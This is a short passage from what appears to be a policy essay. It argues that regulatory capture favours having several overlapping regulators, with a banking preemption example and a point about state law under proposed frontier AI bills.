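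Agency capture is therefore a strong argument against relying on a single regulator, but a weak one for leaving regulation to industry. Companies find it harder to win over several bodies that answer to different people. When the banking regulator sided with Citibank, the states were still trying to protect cardholders, and the damage came from the regulator's power to stop them. Under any of the three frontier AI bills before Congress, a developer that won over the new federal regulator would still have to obey stronger state laws.
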